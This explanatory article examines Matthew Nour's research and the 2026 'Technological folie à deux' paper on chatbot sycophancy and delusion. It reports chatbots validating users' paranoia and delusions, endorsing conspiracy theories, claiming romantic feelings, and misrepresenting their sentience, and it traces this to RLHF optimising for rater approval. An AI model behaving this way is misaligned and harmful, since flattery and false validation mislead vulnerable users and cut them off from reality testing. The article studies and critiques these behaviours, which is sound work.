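# Matthew Nour on "technological folie à deux": chatbots, sycophancy and delusion

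## Who is Matthew Nour, and what did Nour study before chatbots?

In March 2026 *Nature Mental Health* published *Technological folie à deux*, an article on the risks that chatbots such as ChatGPT may pose to people prone to mental illness. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argued that a chatbot's tendency to agree and a user's own biases can reinforce each other until a false belief takes hold. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two closely connected people. The idea drew attention partly because newspapers were already reporting delusions, suicides and an attempted killing among people who had grown attached to a chatbot. Matthew Nour and Alastair Reid, who co-wrote the article, had met similar cases among their own patients in UK clinics.

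Nour is a neuroscientist and consultant psychiatrist (consultant is the senior grade of hospital doctor in Britain). According to the University of Oxford's profile page, *Dr Matthew Nour*, Nour studied medicine, neuroscience and philosophy at Oxford, combined medical training with research posts at King's College London and Imperial College London, and in 2018 won a fellowship for a PhD at University College London (UCL). Zeb Kurth-Nelson of Google DeepMind, the second author of the chatbot article, was one of Nour's two PhD supervisors. Nour returned to Oxford in 2022 and is a senior clinical researcher there. Nour also has a research fellowship at UCL's centre for computational psychiatry, a field that describes mental illness with mathematical models of how people learn and decide.

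Nour is also a Principal Applied Scientist at Microsoft AI. The 2026 article discloses this affiliation, but the July 2025 preprint lists only Nour's posts at Oxford, UCL and the National Health Service, so Nour may have moved to Microsoft between the two versions. Microsoft sells chatbots, which makes the job relevant when weighing the article's recommendations for AI companies. It is hard to say in which direction the job might bias the article, since its main claim is unwelcome to any company that sells chatbots.

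### The article and its nine authors

Dohnány and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint online on 25 July 2025, before peer review. Three days later they replaced it with a version that added a ninth author, Iason Gabriel. The peer-reviewed article followed on 10 March 2026, with "mental illness" in the subtitle changed to "mental health".

Sebastian Dohnány, of Oxford's psychiatry department, is the first author, and Nour is the last and corresponding author. Eleanor Spens works in clinical neuroscience at Oxford, and Reid works in an NHS team that treats people early in a psychotic illness. Christopher Summerfield works in experimental psychology at Oxford and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Lennart Luettgau also works at the institute. Murray Shanahan is at Imperial College London and Gabriel is at the University of London's School of Advanced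 Study. Both also hold senior posts at Google DeepMind. The preprint lists these posts and includes a statement that there were no competing financial interests. Nour's funding came from the Wellcome Trust and a public clinical lectureship.

The article is a Perspective, a format in which researchers argue for a view. Its only new data come from a simulation in which a language model plays both the user and the chatbot. Nour and co-authors did not recruit patients for it or follow chatbot users over time.

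### How people with psychosis weigh evidence

Psychosis is a state in which a person loses touch with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds with firm conviction despite strong contrary evidence, such as the belief that colleagues are poisoning the office coffee. Two ordinary abilities usually keep such ideas in check. Belief updating means changing one's confidence in a belief when new evidence arrives. If a colleague drinks the same coffee and stays well, the suspicion should weaken. Reality testing means checking one's interpretation of events against the world and other people's views, for example by asking a friend to taste the coffee.

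Much of the research on belief updating in psychosis uses a game with beads. An experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with the colours reversed, then hides the jars and draws beads from one of them, one at a time. The participant can ask for as many beads as they like before saying which jar they came from. Researchers call it "jumping to conclusions" when someone decides after only one or two beads, and people with psychosis do this more often than others. Nour and co-authors cite two meta-analyses on the bias and suggest it may reflect a tendency to give new information too much weight relative to prior beliefs.

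The arithmetic of the game gives some reason to doubt that reading. If both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead makes the probability of the mostly red jar 85%. A second red bead raises it to about 97% (0.85² divided by the sum of 0.85² and 0.15²), so stopping there is a decent bet. Someone could decide early because they overweight each bead or because they settle for less certainty than other people want, and the number of beads they draw isn't enough to distinguish the two.

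If people with psychosis are so easily moved by new evidence, why are delusions so hard to shift? *Neural correlates of uncertainty processing in psychosis spectrum disorder*, a 2025 paper, describes competing answers. On the "aberrant salience" account, misfiring of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, makes trivial events feel important. People then overweight new evidence in general, or take a small mismatch with what they expected as a sign that the world has changed. In experiments on reward learning, people on the psychosis spectrum switch between options sooner and learn faster from small errors, which fits this account. But in other experiments, people with schizophrenia did the opposite and tended to stick with a belief after circumstances had changed. Research on perception suggests that the answer depends on the level of the belief, from raw sensation up to abstract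 ideas.

This dispute matters for any claim about chatbots. If a user overweights new evidence, a chatbot's agreement could change the user's beliefs considerably, but so could its disagreement. The danger would then lie mainly in sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says. If the user's belief is already rigid, the chatbot's objections may achieve very little, and its agreement does harm by shielding the user from contrary views. Nour and co-authors rely on the overweighting account, but qualify it with "potentially".

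### Nour's own experiments

In a research summary for the University of Oxford, Nour describes investigating dopamine's role in psychotic disorders before the PhD. The main result appeared in 2018 in *Dopaminergic basis for signalling belief updates, but not surprise*, in which Nour, Dahoun and colleagues asked whether the brain separates informative events from merely surprising ones. In their example, the green man and red man light up together at a pedestrian crossing, which is surprising but gives no information about whether it is safe to cross.

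Thirty-nine healthy volunteers played 180 rounds of a guessing game in a brain scanner. On each round they saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost between 10 and 30 pence. At any moment, only the shape or only the tone predicted whether they would win or lose, and it was right about 90% of the time. The useful cue switched between shape and tone five or six times in every 60 rounds. After each round, the volunteers rated how sure they were about which cue currently mattered.

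On half of the rounds the shape and the tone predicted the same outcome. Say both promised a win and the volunteer lost. The chance of that was 10% whichever sense mattered, so the loss was surprising but should have left the volunteer's belief exactly where it was. On the other rounds the cues conflicted. Take a volunteer who is 80% sure that shapes matter, sees a winning shape with a losing tone, and then loses. By Bayes' rule that confidence should fall to about 31%:

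0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

Nour and colleagues measured surprise as the negative logarithm of the outcome's probability, the standard measure in information theory. They measured informativeness as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs before and after the outcome, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. When both cues agree and both turn out wrong, the surprise is large and the divergence is zero.

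Activity in the midbrain and ventral striatum, two dopamine-rich regions, rose with the size of the belief update and not with surprise as such. Dopamine receptor scans of 36 of the volunteers gave further evidence of a link to dopamine, as those with more available receptors in the midbrain had a weaker update signal there (rank correlation of −0.43).

The volunteers also filled in a questionnaire on paranoid thoughts. None had a diagnosed illness, but those who reported more paranoid thoughts matched the answers of an ideal Bayesian reasoner less closely (correlation −0.60). They also distinguished less sharply between informative and uninformative rounds, though this correlation was weak (−0.32) and its confidence interval nearly included zero. Across the whole group, people who did badly at the game tended to be those who changed their beliefs after uninformative rounds, and memory span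 did not explain this.

The study found a link between dopamine and the update signal in the brain, and a separate link between paranoia and behaviour in the game. Paranoia scores did not correlate significantly with the update signal, so the data don't show that dopamine causes paranoia. The behavioural link is consistent with the work of Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues (2020), who in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* also trace paranoia to a kind of learning that need not involve other people.

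This finding is the closest of Nour's earlier results to the argument about chatbots. If a chatbot would agree with a user whether or not the user is right, its agreement carries no information, just like an outcome on the rounds where shape and tone matched. The beliefs of someone who updated on that agreement anyway, as a careful reasoner would not, would drift. But this is only an analogy, since the finding comes from healthy people playing a game about shapes and tones for pennies, without any conversation.

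During the PhD, Nour moved on to studying patients. Schizophrenia is a severe illness, usually with recurring psychosis, that affects close to 1% of people at some point. In *Impaired neural replay of inferred relationships in schizophrenia*, Nour, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the illness disturbs "replay". When a rat rests after exploring a maze, the brain cells that fired along its route fire again in the same order, many times faster. Neuroscientists think replay helps build an internal map of how things relate, including relations the animal never saw directly.

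The study compared 28 patients with 27 healthy people of similar age, IQ and education. Participants had to work out the order of eight pictures in two hidden chains of four. They saw only scrambled sequences that mixed pieces of both chains, and applied a rule they had practised beforehand: the first and last steps of each sequence were genuine, and the middle step was false. Meanwhile, a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of their brains, and the researchers used these recordings to train software to recognise the pattern for each picture. They then looked for those patterns during five minutes of rest.

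Patients learned which pictures belonged to which chain as fast as the healthy group. They were slower to learn the order within a chain, especially when they had to infer the order of two pictures they hadn't seen side by side. By the last quiz before the rest period, they had nearly caught up (about 93% correct against 98%). During rest, however, the healthy group's brains replayed the inferred order at 40 to 60 milliseconds per step, while the patient group showed no significant replay. The difference between the groups remained when Nour and colleagues excluded patients on antipsychotic drugs that block dopamine receptors.

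The researchers say that a weak grasp of unseen relations could plausibly lead to false inferences about other people's intentions. They also report that replay had no clear relation to the symptoms patients described. Three further patients declined the scan because of paranoia, so the sample may have lost some of the people who would have been most informative on this point. Other researchers have since taken up the idea in *The shallow cognitive map hypothesis*, which predicts a link between disordered thinking and disorganised maps in the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory.

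In *Trajectories through semantic spaces in schizophrenia and the relationship to ripple bursts* (2023), Nour, McNamee and colleagues extended this interest to language. They treated a person's successive word choices as a path through a space in which words of similar meaning lie close together. Meaning influenced the word choices of patients with schizophrenia less than those of other participants, and the researchers related this difference to brain recordings of the kind used in the replay study.

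Nour's older research connects to chatbots here because language models also work with statistical relations between words. Nour and co-authors warn that chatbots may respond badly to the unusual speech of people in psychosis or mania, because such speech differs from most of the text on which companies train and test their models. The 2023 study supports the premise that patients' word choices differ measurably, but it did not examine how chatbots respond to them.

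None of the three studies tested chatbot use, and the 2026 article cites none of them among its 114 references. When Nour and co-authors claim that people with psychosis are at greater risk, they draw on other groups' research on jumping to conclusions, surveys of loneliness among people with psychiatric diagnoses, and what Nour and Reid had seen in clinic. The argument about loneliness doesn't depend on a theory of dopamine or replay, because someone who sees few other people has few chances for reality testing and is likely to spend more time with a chatbot.

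## How does the paper say a chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's false beliefs?

Nour and co-authors argue that the way companies train chatbots makes them agree with users far too readily. A lonely user with a suspicion might not be harmed by a chatbot that agreed only when it had good reason to.

### Why chatbots agree

Companies train a chatbot's language model in two phases. First, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. Then companies adjust it towards answers that people want, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters score a sample of the model's answers for quality and safety, and training then makes the kinds of answer they liked more likely. This can make a chatbot more cheerful and less likely to produce harmful content.

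But raters, like other people, enjoy hearing that they are right. Nour and co-authors point to confirmation bias (giving extra weight to information that fits one's existing beliefs) and motivated reasoning (reasoning toward a comforting conclusion). If raters score an answer slightly higher because it supports the user's view, training reinforces agreement along with the other qualities they liked. Users add to the pressure toward agreement by going back to the chatbots that validate them.

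"Technological folie à deux" calls this a proxy failure, which happens when optimising a measurable stand-in for a goal leads away from the goal. Here the goal is an answer that serves the user in the long run, and the stand-in is a rater's thumbs up. The paper compares this to judging academics by how often other people cite them. Some side effects of training are harder to foresee than sycophancy. In one study the paper cites, training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and endorse users' mistakes.

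There is good evidence that chatbots are sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite tests in which a simple remark such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer about 64% of the time. That is an average over seven model families, whose rates ranged from 47% to 95%.

Nour and co-authors argue that companies can't simply train sycophancy out of a chatbot because nobody can fully check what a model has learned. Researchers can't yet read a network's internal computations well enough, and the reasoning that some models write out before answering is not a reliable guide to those computations. Testing can't fully check a model either, because users can type endless different things and the same message can produce different replies. Companies therefore can't guarantee safe behaviour, but progress is still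 possible because sycophancy is visible in a model's output and researchers already measure it.

### Why users believe them

Nour and co-authors think that users often fail to discount a chatbot's sycophancy because they judge chatbots by habits that work with people. A friend's certainty is usually a reason to take a claim more seriously, but a chatbot produces fluent and confident sentences whether or not they are true.

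The conversation can also start to feel personal. People readily attribute feelings, intentions and even consciousness to machines, a tendency psychologists call anthropomorphism. Chatbots encourage this through companionship-reinforcing behaviours, which invite users to form a social or emotional bond with them. These behaviours include sycophancy, human-like mannerisms, prolonging a conversation after the question has been answered, and giving replies that deepen the user's isolation.

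The chatbot adapts to the text of the current conversation without any change to its trained parameters. This in-context learning makes it seem even more personal. Dohnány and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the example of a user typing "thanks!" instead of "thanks", which reveals a preference that can affect later replies.

The evidence that a bond with a chatbot makes users more persuadable is thin, as Nour and co-authors admit. They cite findings that the heaviest users of ChatGPT are more likely to see it as a friend and also do worse psychologically and socially. But those findings compare different people at one time, so they can't show which came first. In another study they cite, which used a general knowledge task, users' beliefs shifted more with how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than with how conscious they thought it was. So a chatbot that someone treats as an intelligent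 source of information might mislead them as easily as one they treat as a friend. Nour and co-authors accept that this could become the more important route in the wider population.

### The loop, step by step

Nour and co-authors call the combined effect bidirectional belief amplification, a loop in which user and chatbot each strengthen the belief the other expresses. The paper's simulated conversations begin with someone whose team went to lunch without them.

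1. The user tells the chatbot that the team may have left them out on purpose.
2. The chatbot validates the suspicion, perhaps by replying that the user's instincts are probably right.
3. The user takes this as an outside opinion from a knowledgeable and sympathetic source, and becomes more confident.
4. The user's next message makes a stronger claim, say that the manager planned it. This joins the conversation history, and the software feeds the whole history to the model before every reply.
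5. Through in-context learning, the model produces a reply that fits the history, so it now builds on the stronger claim. The user reads it, and the cycle repeats.

A chatbot and a user can strengthen each other's false beliefs without any single reply looking alarming. The conversation history includes the chatbot's own earlier replies, so once it has endorsed a theory, that endorsement affects what it writes next. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) therefore split the loop into four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, and the influence of each one's earlier messages on its own later ones.

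Along with the suspicion, the user may also come to believe that the chatbot understands them better than other people do. They may then talk to friends less, which leaves fewer chances for reality testing. Nour and co-authors call this a "single-person echo chamber", in which the chatbot returns users' own interpretations in amplified form and users mistake them for outside confirmation.

Without saved memory, starting a new conversation would clear the history and interrupt the loop. In their technical primer, Nour and co-authors describe two features that can carry information from one conversation to the next. Users can write standing instructions about themselves and how they want the chatbot to behave, and some systems search an external store of personal information when replying. If that store contains a note that the user's colleagues are hostile, the chatbot may start the next conversation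 treating the suspicion as fact, without the user's original doubts. A user who dislikes contradiction can also tell the chatbot not to contradict them. Nour and co-authors suggest that companies might train the retrieval software on human preferences, which could bias what it retrieves. They expect personalisation to increase, but they have no data on whether memory prolongs the loop.

### How far could agreement move someone?

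The following illustrative calculation is not from the paper. A user thinks there is a 10% probability (odds of 1 to 9) that the team left them out on purpose. The user raises the suspicion five times, and the chatbot agrees every time.

By Bayes' rule, each reply should multiply the odds by a ratio: the chance that the chatbot would agree if the suspicion were true, divided by the chance that it would agree if the suspicion were false. Say the user assumes those chances are 80% and 40%. Each reply then doubles the odds, and if the user treats the five replies as independent evidence, the odds become

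1/9 × 2⁵ = 32/9, which is a probability of 32/41, or about 78%.

If each of five replies doubles the user's odds, the user's confidence rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and 78%. If each reply triples the odds, they reach 27 to 1, or about 96%.

If the user knows that the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the belief was true, the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 10% however many times it agrees. A user who thinks the first reply was informative but the other four repeated it should end at 18%. The rest of the rise to 78% comes from counting the repeated replies as new evidence.

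Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. If a chatbot picks its examples to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats them as independent evidence, the user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. This happens even to a perfectly rational user with no wish to be right.

The researchers also tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people can easily guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and a chatbot then offered another set. When the sets were random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without special instructions, and participants' confidence with it rose about as much as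 with chatbots prompted to be sycophantic.

This supports the arithmetic well, but it is weaker evidence that warmth is to blame. Among people whose chatbot was told to flatter them but not which numbers to offer, 11.8% got the right answer, which is no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The task also took about five minutes, and participants had no personal stake in their beliefs about even numbers.

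Recognising an echo is harder in practice than in the calculation, because real replies mix echoes with useful information. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. Over 100 rounds, this user became 99% confident in a falsehood much less often than a naive user did, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, the sycophancy was so obvious that the user stopped trusting the replies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements didn't remove the risk, because it could still select the truths that suited the user.

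The same simulation shows a weakness in the lunch example. A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, including doubts about the suspicion. Simulated users voice each view with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so someone who gives the suspicion a 10% chance of being true would usually say that the team meant no harm, and the chatbot would agree. Their belief would climb to 78% only if they brought up the suspicion every time, which sounds more like a person who can't stop thinking about it than one with a passing worry.

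### Who is at greater risk?

Nour and co-authors think the loop could affect anyone to some degree, but they expect it to do more harm to people with mental health conditions. If people with psychosis do give too much weight to new information, each reply in the lunch example might triple the odds for them, compared with doubling them for someone else.

The authors argue that socially anxious people may come to prefer a chatbot to human company because it won't reject them and has no needs to negotiate. This avoidance brings relief now but hinders recovery and removes chances for reality testing, which the authors count as another proxy failure. They also expect companionship-reinforcing behaviours to appeal strongly to people with insecure attachment, who tend to fear abandonment or keep others at a distance. Isolated people spend longer with chatbots, and earlier research on gadgets found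 that they are also more inclined to treat technology as human.

Isolation is the only one of these links for which the paper cites direct evidence from chatbot users. Studies from OpenAI and MIT found that heavy use was associated with loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly because of a subset of very isolated participants. These findings don't establish cause, and the studies measured wellbeing rather than false beliefs. For psychosis, the paper relies on research on jumping to conclusions, which involved no chatbot. For attachment, it cites a 2002 article that predates today's chatbots and a benchmark of chatbot behavior. The case for social anxiety is mainly an inference from what the condition is like. To show that any of these groups is at greater risk from the loop, researchers would have to compare how far a chatbot's agreement shifts beliefs in people with and without the condition,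 and the paper cites no such study.

The preprint predicted that people who actively avoid others, as in social anxiety, would use chatbots more than people who withdraw passively, as some people with schizophrenia do. The 2026 article leaves out this distinction. If the prediction is right, some of the people most prone to delusions may not be the heaviest chatbot users.

### Is it really a folie à deux?

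The French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret gave the classic account of *folie à deux* in 1877. In it, a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to a close companion, usually someone more impressionable, while the two live cut off from people who might correct them.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the comparison with *folie à deux* fits chatbots badly. If the chatbot passes on the delusion, the comparison attributes psychosis to software. It also treats the user as a healthy person who has picked up an absurd idea, when many of the reported users seem to have been seriously ill. They call the comparison "more figurative than accurate" and point out that the latest diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate diagnosis.

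But in the loop Nour and co-authors describe, the user voices the suspicion first, so the chatbot is closer to the impressionable companion, who adopts the idea and then repeats it with more conviction. Mehta and colleagues also read the comparison this way.

A chatbot may, however, have no beliefs at all. Nour and co-authors reply that they use "belief" and "delusion" as shorthand for a chatbot's capacity to role-play someone who has beliefs, and that they make no strong claim about sentience or what goes on inside the model. The mechanism they describe doesn't require the chatbot to have beliefs, only that its messages and the user's affect each other. But this makes the name "technological folie à deux" rather loose, since a delusion with one believer isn't shared in the ordinary sense.

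Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, accept the comparison to folie à deux and try to extend it. They argue that a chatbot can stabilise a delusion without believing anything, as long as it stays coherent and responsive. They add that people take disagreement from each other seriously because it puts the relationship at risk. A chatbot risks no relationship by disagreeing, they argue, so a user may dismiss its objections as company procedure. If they are right, making chatbots less sycophantic would help less than one might hope. However, they rely on philosophical argument and a few sample dialogues, and don't measure how users respond to objections.

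The San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata has drawn a similar parallel. In the Slow Boring newsletter article *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Sakata described *folie à deux* as two people with early delusions who reinforce each other, and reported "seeing something similar with chatbots". Sakata had treated 12 patients in hospital whose psychotic episodes followed obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, such as earlier mental illness or drug use, and Sakata thought AI worsens psychosis in vulnerable people but does not cause it. Sakata compared chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without giving it to every smoker. This comparison fits poorly with the claim that AI does not cause psychosis, because cigarettes do cause lung cancer.

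### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The preprint's summary named two chatbot tendencies, agreeableness and adaptability. Dohnány and colleagues called adaptability a key driver of anthropomorphism and warned that personalised chatbots could end up "hacking" human social cognition. The 2026 summary focuses on companionship-reinforcing behaviours, such as sycophancy and role-play. In-context learning is still part of the loop, but the emphasis has moved from what language models can do to how chatbots present themselves to users. Companies have more control over this presentation, and the 2026 article describes the balance between companionship and boundaries as partly a design choice.

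The 2026 version of the paper also softens several claims from the 2025 preprint. The preprint said that people with mental health conditions "face increased risks", while the 2026 version says they "may face" them. The preprint described the loop as "ultimately resulting in" a technological *folie à deux*, and the later version says it resembles one "in the extreme". The preprint also said training would "invariably" encode raters' biases, but the 2026 version says only that these biases are "liable" to end up in the model.

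Between the preprint and the 2026 article, the claim about vulnerable users became more cautious in the summary but slightly less cautious in the main text. The preprint's main text says people with mental health difficulties "may be more vulnerable", whereas the article's main text says people with mental health conditions are "likely to be at greater risk".

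## What evidence is there for the feedback loop, and how have other researchers responded?

Nour and co-authors simulated the lunch conversation with two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one as the user and one as the chatbot, to see whether the loop could happen at all. Other researchers have since looked for the loop in the chat logs of people who became delusional, and psychiatrists have searched hospital records for patients whose psychosis got worse alongside chatbot use.

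### The simulation

Nour and co-authors wrote five profiles for the user, with varying degrees of paranoia about the workplace, and six for the chatbot, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran each of the 30 pairings ten times, producing 300 ten-turn conversations. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

If both sides become more paranoid during a conversation, this doesn't show that they affect each other, since each might be escalating on its own. The researchers therefore used a time-lagged regression, which predicts a score from the scores one step earlier. In simplified form, the equation for the user is:

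user's paranoia now = *b* × chatbot's paranoia one step earlier + *c* × user's own earlier paranoia + adjustments for the pairing and the stage of the conversation

A second equation swaps the user and the chatbot. If *b* is zero, the chatbot's last message doesn't help to predict the user's next one beyond what the user's own earlier messages already predict. Dohnány and colleagues' preprint and the published article both report values of *b* well above zero (p < 0.001 in each case):

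| Direction of influence | Preprint, 2025 | Article, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.365 | 0.374 |
| User to chatbot | 0.524 | 0.450 |

If these coefficients are in rating points, a chatbot message that scored one point higher was followed by a user message that scored about 0.37 points higher. The drop from 0.524 to 0.450 doesn't change the conclusion, and it probably comes from a rerun or a change in the analysis, since the two versions describe the same design.

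The bigger problem is that no human took part. GPT-4o-mini adapts to the text of a conversation whichever role it plays, so the simulated user may have drifted towards the chatbot's view through in-context learning, just as the chatbot drifted towards the user's. A real person might get bored, ask a colleague about the lunch or go to bed. Nour and co-authors accept that simulated users provide little evidence about human thinking. They claim only that the results show a chatbot's tendency to adapt to paranoia in unhelpful ways and provide a basis for controlled tests.

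Even that smaller claim needs care, because the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. They did this to imitate what a chatbot might become after long use by one person. The conversations can therefore show how a paranoid chatbot affects an exchange, but not how often an ordinary chatbot becomes paranoid. The same model also wrote and graded the messages, so any quirk in what it treats as paranoid would affect both the writing and the grading. Finally, prediction over time doesn't establish cause, because both copies of the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story in which suspicion builds from line to line.

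### The loop in real conversations

No ethics committee would allow the best test, which would be to give some people a sycophantic chatbot and others a more critical one and see who became delusional. Mehta and colleagues instead analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had already been through a delusional episode. The participants were found through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and through media contacts. At least ten of them mostly used GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. Many believed that their chatbot was sentient, or that they had discovered a scientific theory with mystical overtones.

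The researchers used a language model to flag messages that endorsed a delusion. It flagged 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users'. When the researchers checked these results against the majority view of three human raters, about a quarter of the flagged chatbot messages and a third of the flagged user messages were false alarms. The raters agreed with one another only moderately.

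In the team's statistical model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional. This effect fades with each turn, but if another delusional message arrives before it has worn off, the two effects add up. The researchers first compared this model with a version in which chatbots had no influence on users, as would be the case if chatbots merely echoed delusions that would have grown anyway. The version without that influence fitted the data much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, with three degrees of freedom).

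They then estimated how long the push from one message lasted along each pathway, and how much influence had built up on average:

| Pathway | Half-life of one message's influence, in turns | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User to own later messages | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

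Users had a strong but brief influence on chatbots. Its estimated initial strength was more than four times that of the chatbots' influence on users, but it faded so fast that the chatbots' influence was larger after about two turns. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbots' influence as longer-lasting, but this is true only relative to the users' influence, since half of it was gone in less than one turn. It stayed high over long stretches because the chatbots kept producing delusional messages.

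The dominant pathway was the chatbot's influence on its own later replies. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven. The researchers compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user starts it. Message for message, though, the chatbots' self-influence was only slightly stronger and longer-lasting than the users'. Much of the difference in average self-influence arises because the chatbots endorsed delusions nearly twice as often as the users, so more of their earlier messages could reinforce delusions in later ones.

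This supports the central claim of Nour and co-authors that the user and the chatbot influence each other, but it puts more emphasis on the chatbot's influence on itself. In their account, the chatbot mostly follows the user, whose claims get stronger with each round. In the chat logs, once a chatbot had endorsed a theory, its own earlier replies did more to sustain the theory than the user's latest message. Nour and co-authors had adjusted for this kind of persistence in their simulation to isolate the influence between the two sides. If Mehta and colleagues are right, this persistence is the largest part of the process, and a chatbot that is less eager to agree could still persist in a claim it made earlier in the conversation.

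However, the chat logs don't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. Suppose a user is becoming manic, and the chatbot only mirrors what the user writes. Because the labels are noisy, the chatbot's reply gives a second reading of the user's condition, so it would help predict the user's next message even if it had no effect on the user. The labelling software also considered the three preceding messages when labelling each one, which could make neighbouring messages look more closely linked than they were. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores errors in the labels, and that the labels record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it.

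The sample is a further limitation. All 19 people had severe episodes and offered their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so the data leave out anyone who raised a suspicion with a chatbot, got some sympathy and soon forgot about it. The study therefore can't estimate how often the loop develops, or test whether people with psychosis are at greater risk from it.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), members of the same team read and coded chat logs from users who reported harm. In every participant's logs, the chatbot claimed romantic feelings or a strong friendship, and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. This fits Nour and co-authors' emphasis on companionship-reinforcing behaviours, but the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, whose chatbots may have been just as affectionate. Participants also devised elaborate rituals and coded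 messages to carry the memory of "their" chatbot from one session to the next, in effect rebuilding the feedback loop themselves.

### What hospital records show

Much of the clinical research concerns "AI psychosis", a media label for delusions or psychosis that arise or worsen alongside heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, recounts that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023, before the work of Nour and co-authors, that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

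Østergaard's group later searched the records of 53,974 patients who had used psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They found "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or one of 20 variant spellings in the notes of 126 patients. Two assessors judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of them. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to learn about their illness or feel less lonely.

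In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard said that chatbot use appeared to contribute "significantly to the consolidation" of grandiose delusions and paranoia. The records can't establish this, because the assessors counted any case in which a chatbot might have contributed, including those where it was only the subject of the delusion, and nobody knows how these patients would have fared without one. But clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could also have missed many cases.

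In a larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. In 28 cases chatbot use had apparently made the psychosis worse, and the researchers classed these as AI psychosis. Another 28 patients had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used AI for neutral purposes such as finding recipes.

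Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral group. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness.

There are more ordinary explanations. Doctors have most reason to ask about everything in a patient's life during a first episode, so they may be more likely to record chatbot use then. Age could matter too, as the patients with AI psychosis had a median age of 27.5, compared with 36.5 for those with delusions about AI. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used generative AI for mental health advice, and these are the peak years for psychosis to begin. If people who are about to become psychotic use chatbots this way as much as their peers do, about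 a fifth of first episodes at that age would involve someone who used AI for mental health advice, even if it had no effect on them.

People in a first psychotic episode may also have been unwell before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had.

The Vanderbilt team also found that 24 of the 28 cases entered the records after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. They note the model's reputation for sycophancy but stress that they can't show cause. I would expect many of the cases to be late anyway, since those months make up more than half of the period they searched and ChatGPT gained users throughout it. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), clinicians at Vanderbilt began the search because they were seeing more patients with delusions related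 to AI, so they may also have become more likely to record such delusions.

The 28 cases are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care there. This figure is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of how common the problem is, because it leaves out people whose doctors never asked and people who never saw a doctor.

### Can a chatbot start a delusion?

The case most often cited as a delusion that began with a chatbot involves a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes it as probably the first clinical account in a peer-reviewed journal. The woman worked in medicine and understood how language models work. She was agitated, with racing thoughts and pressured speech, after long conversations with GPT-4o.

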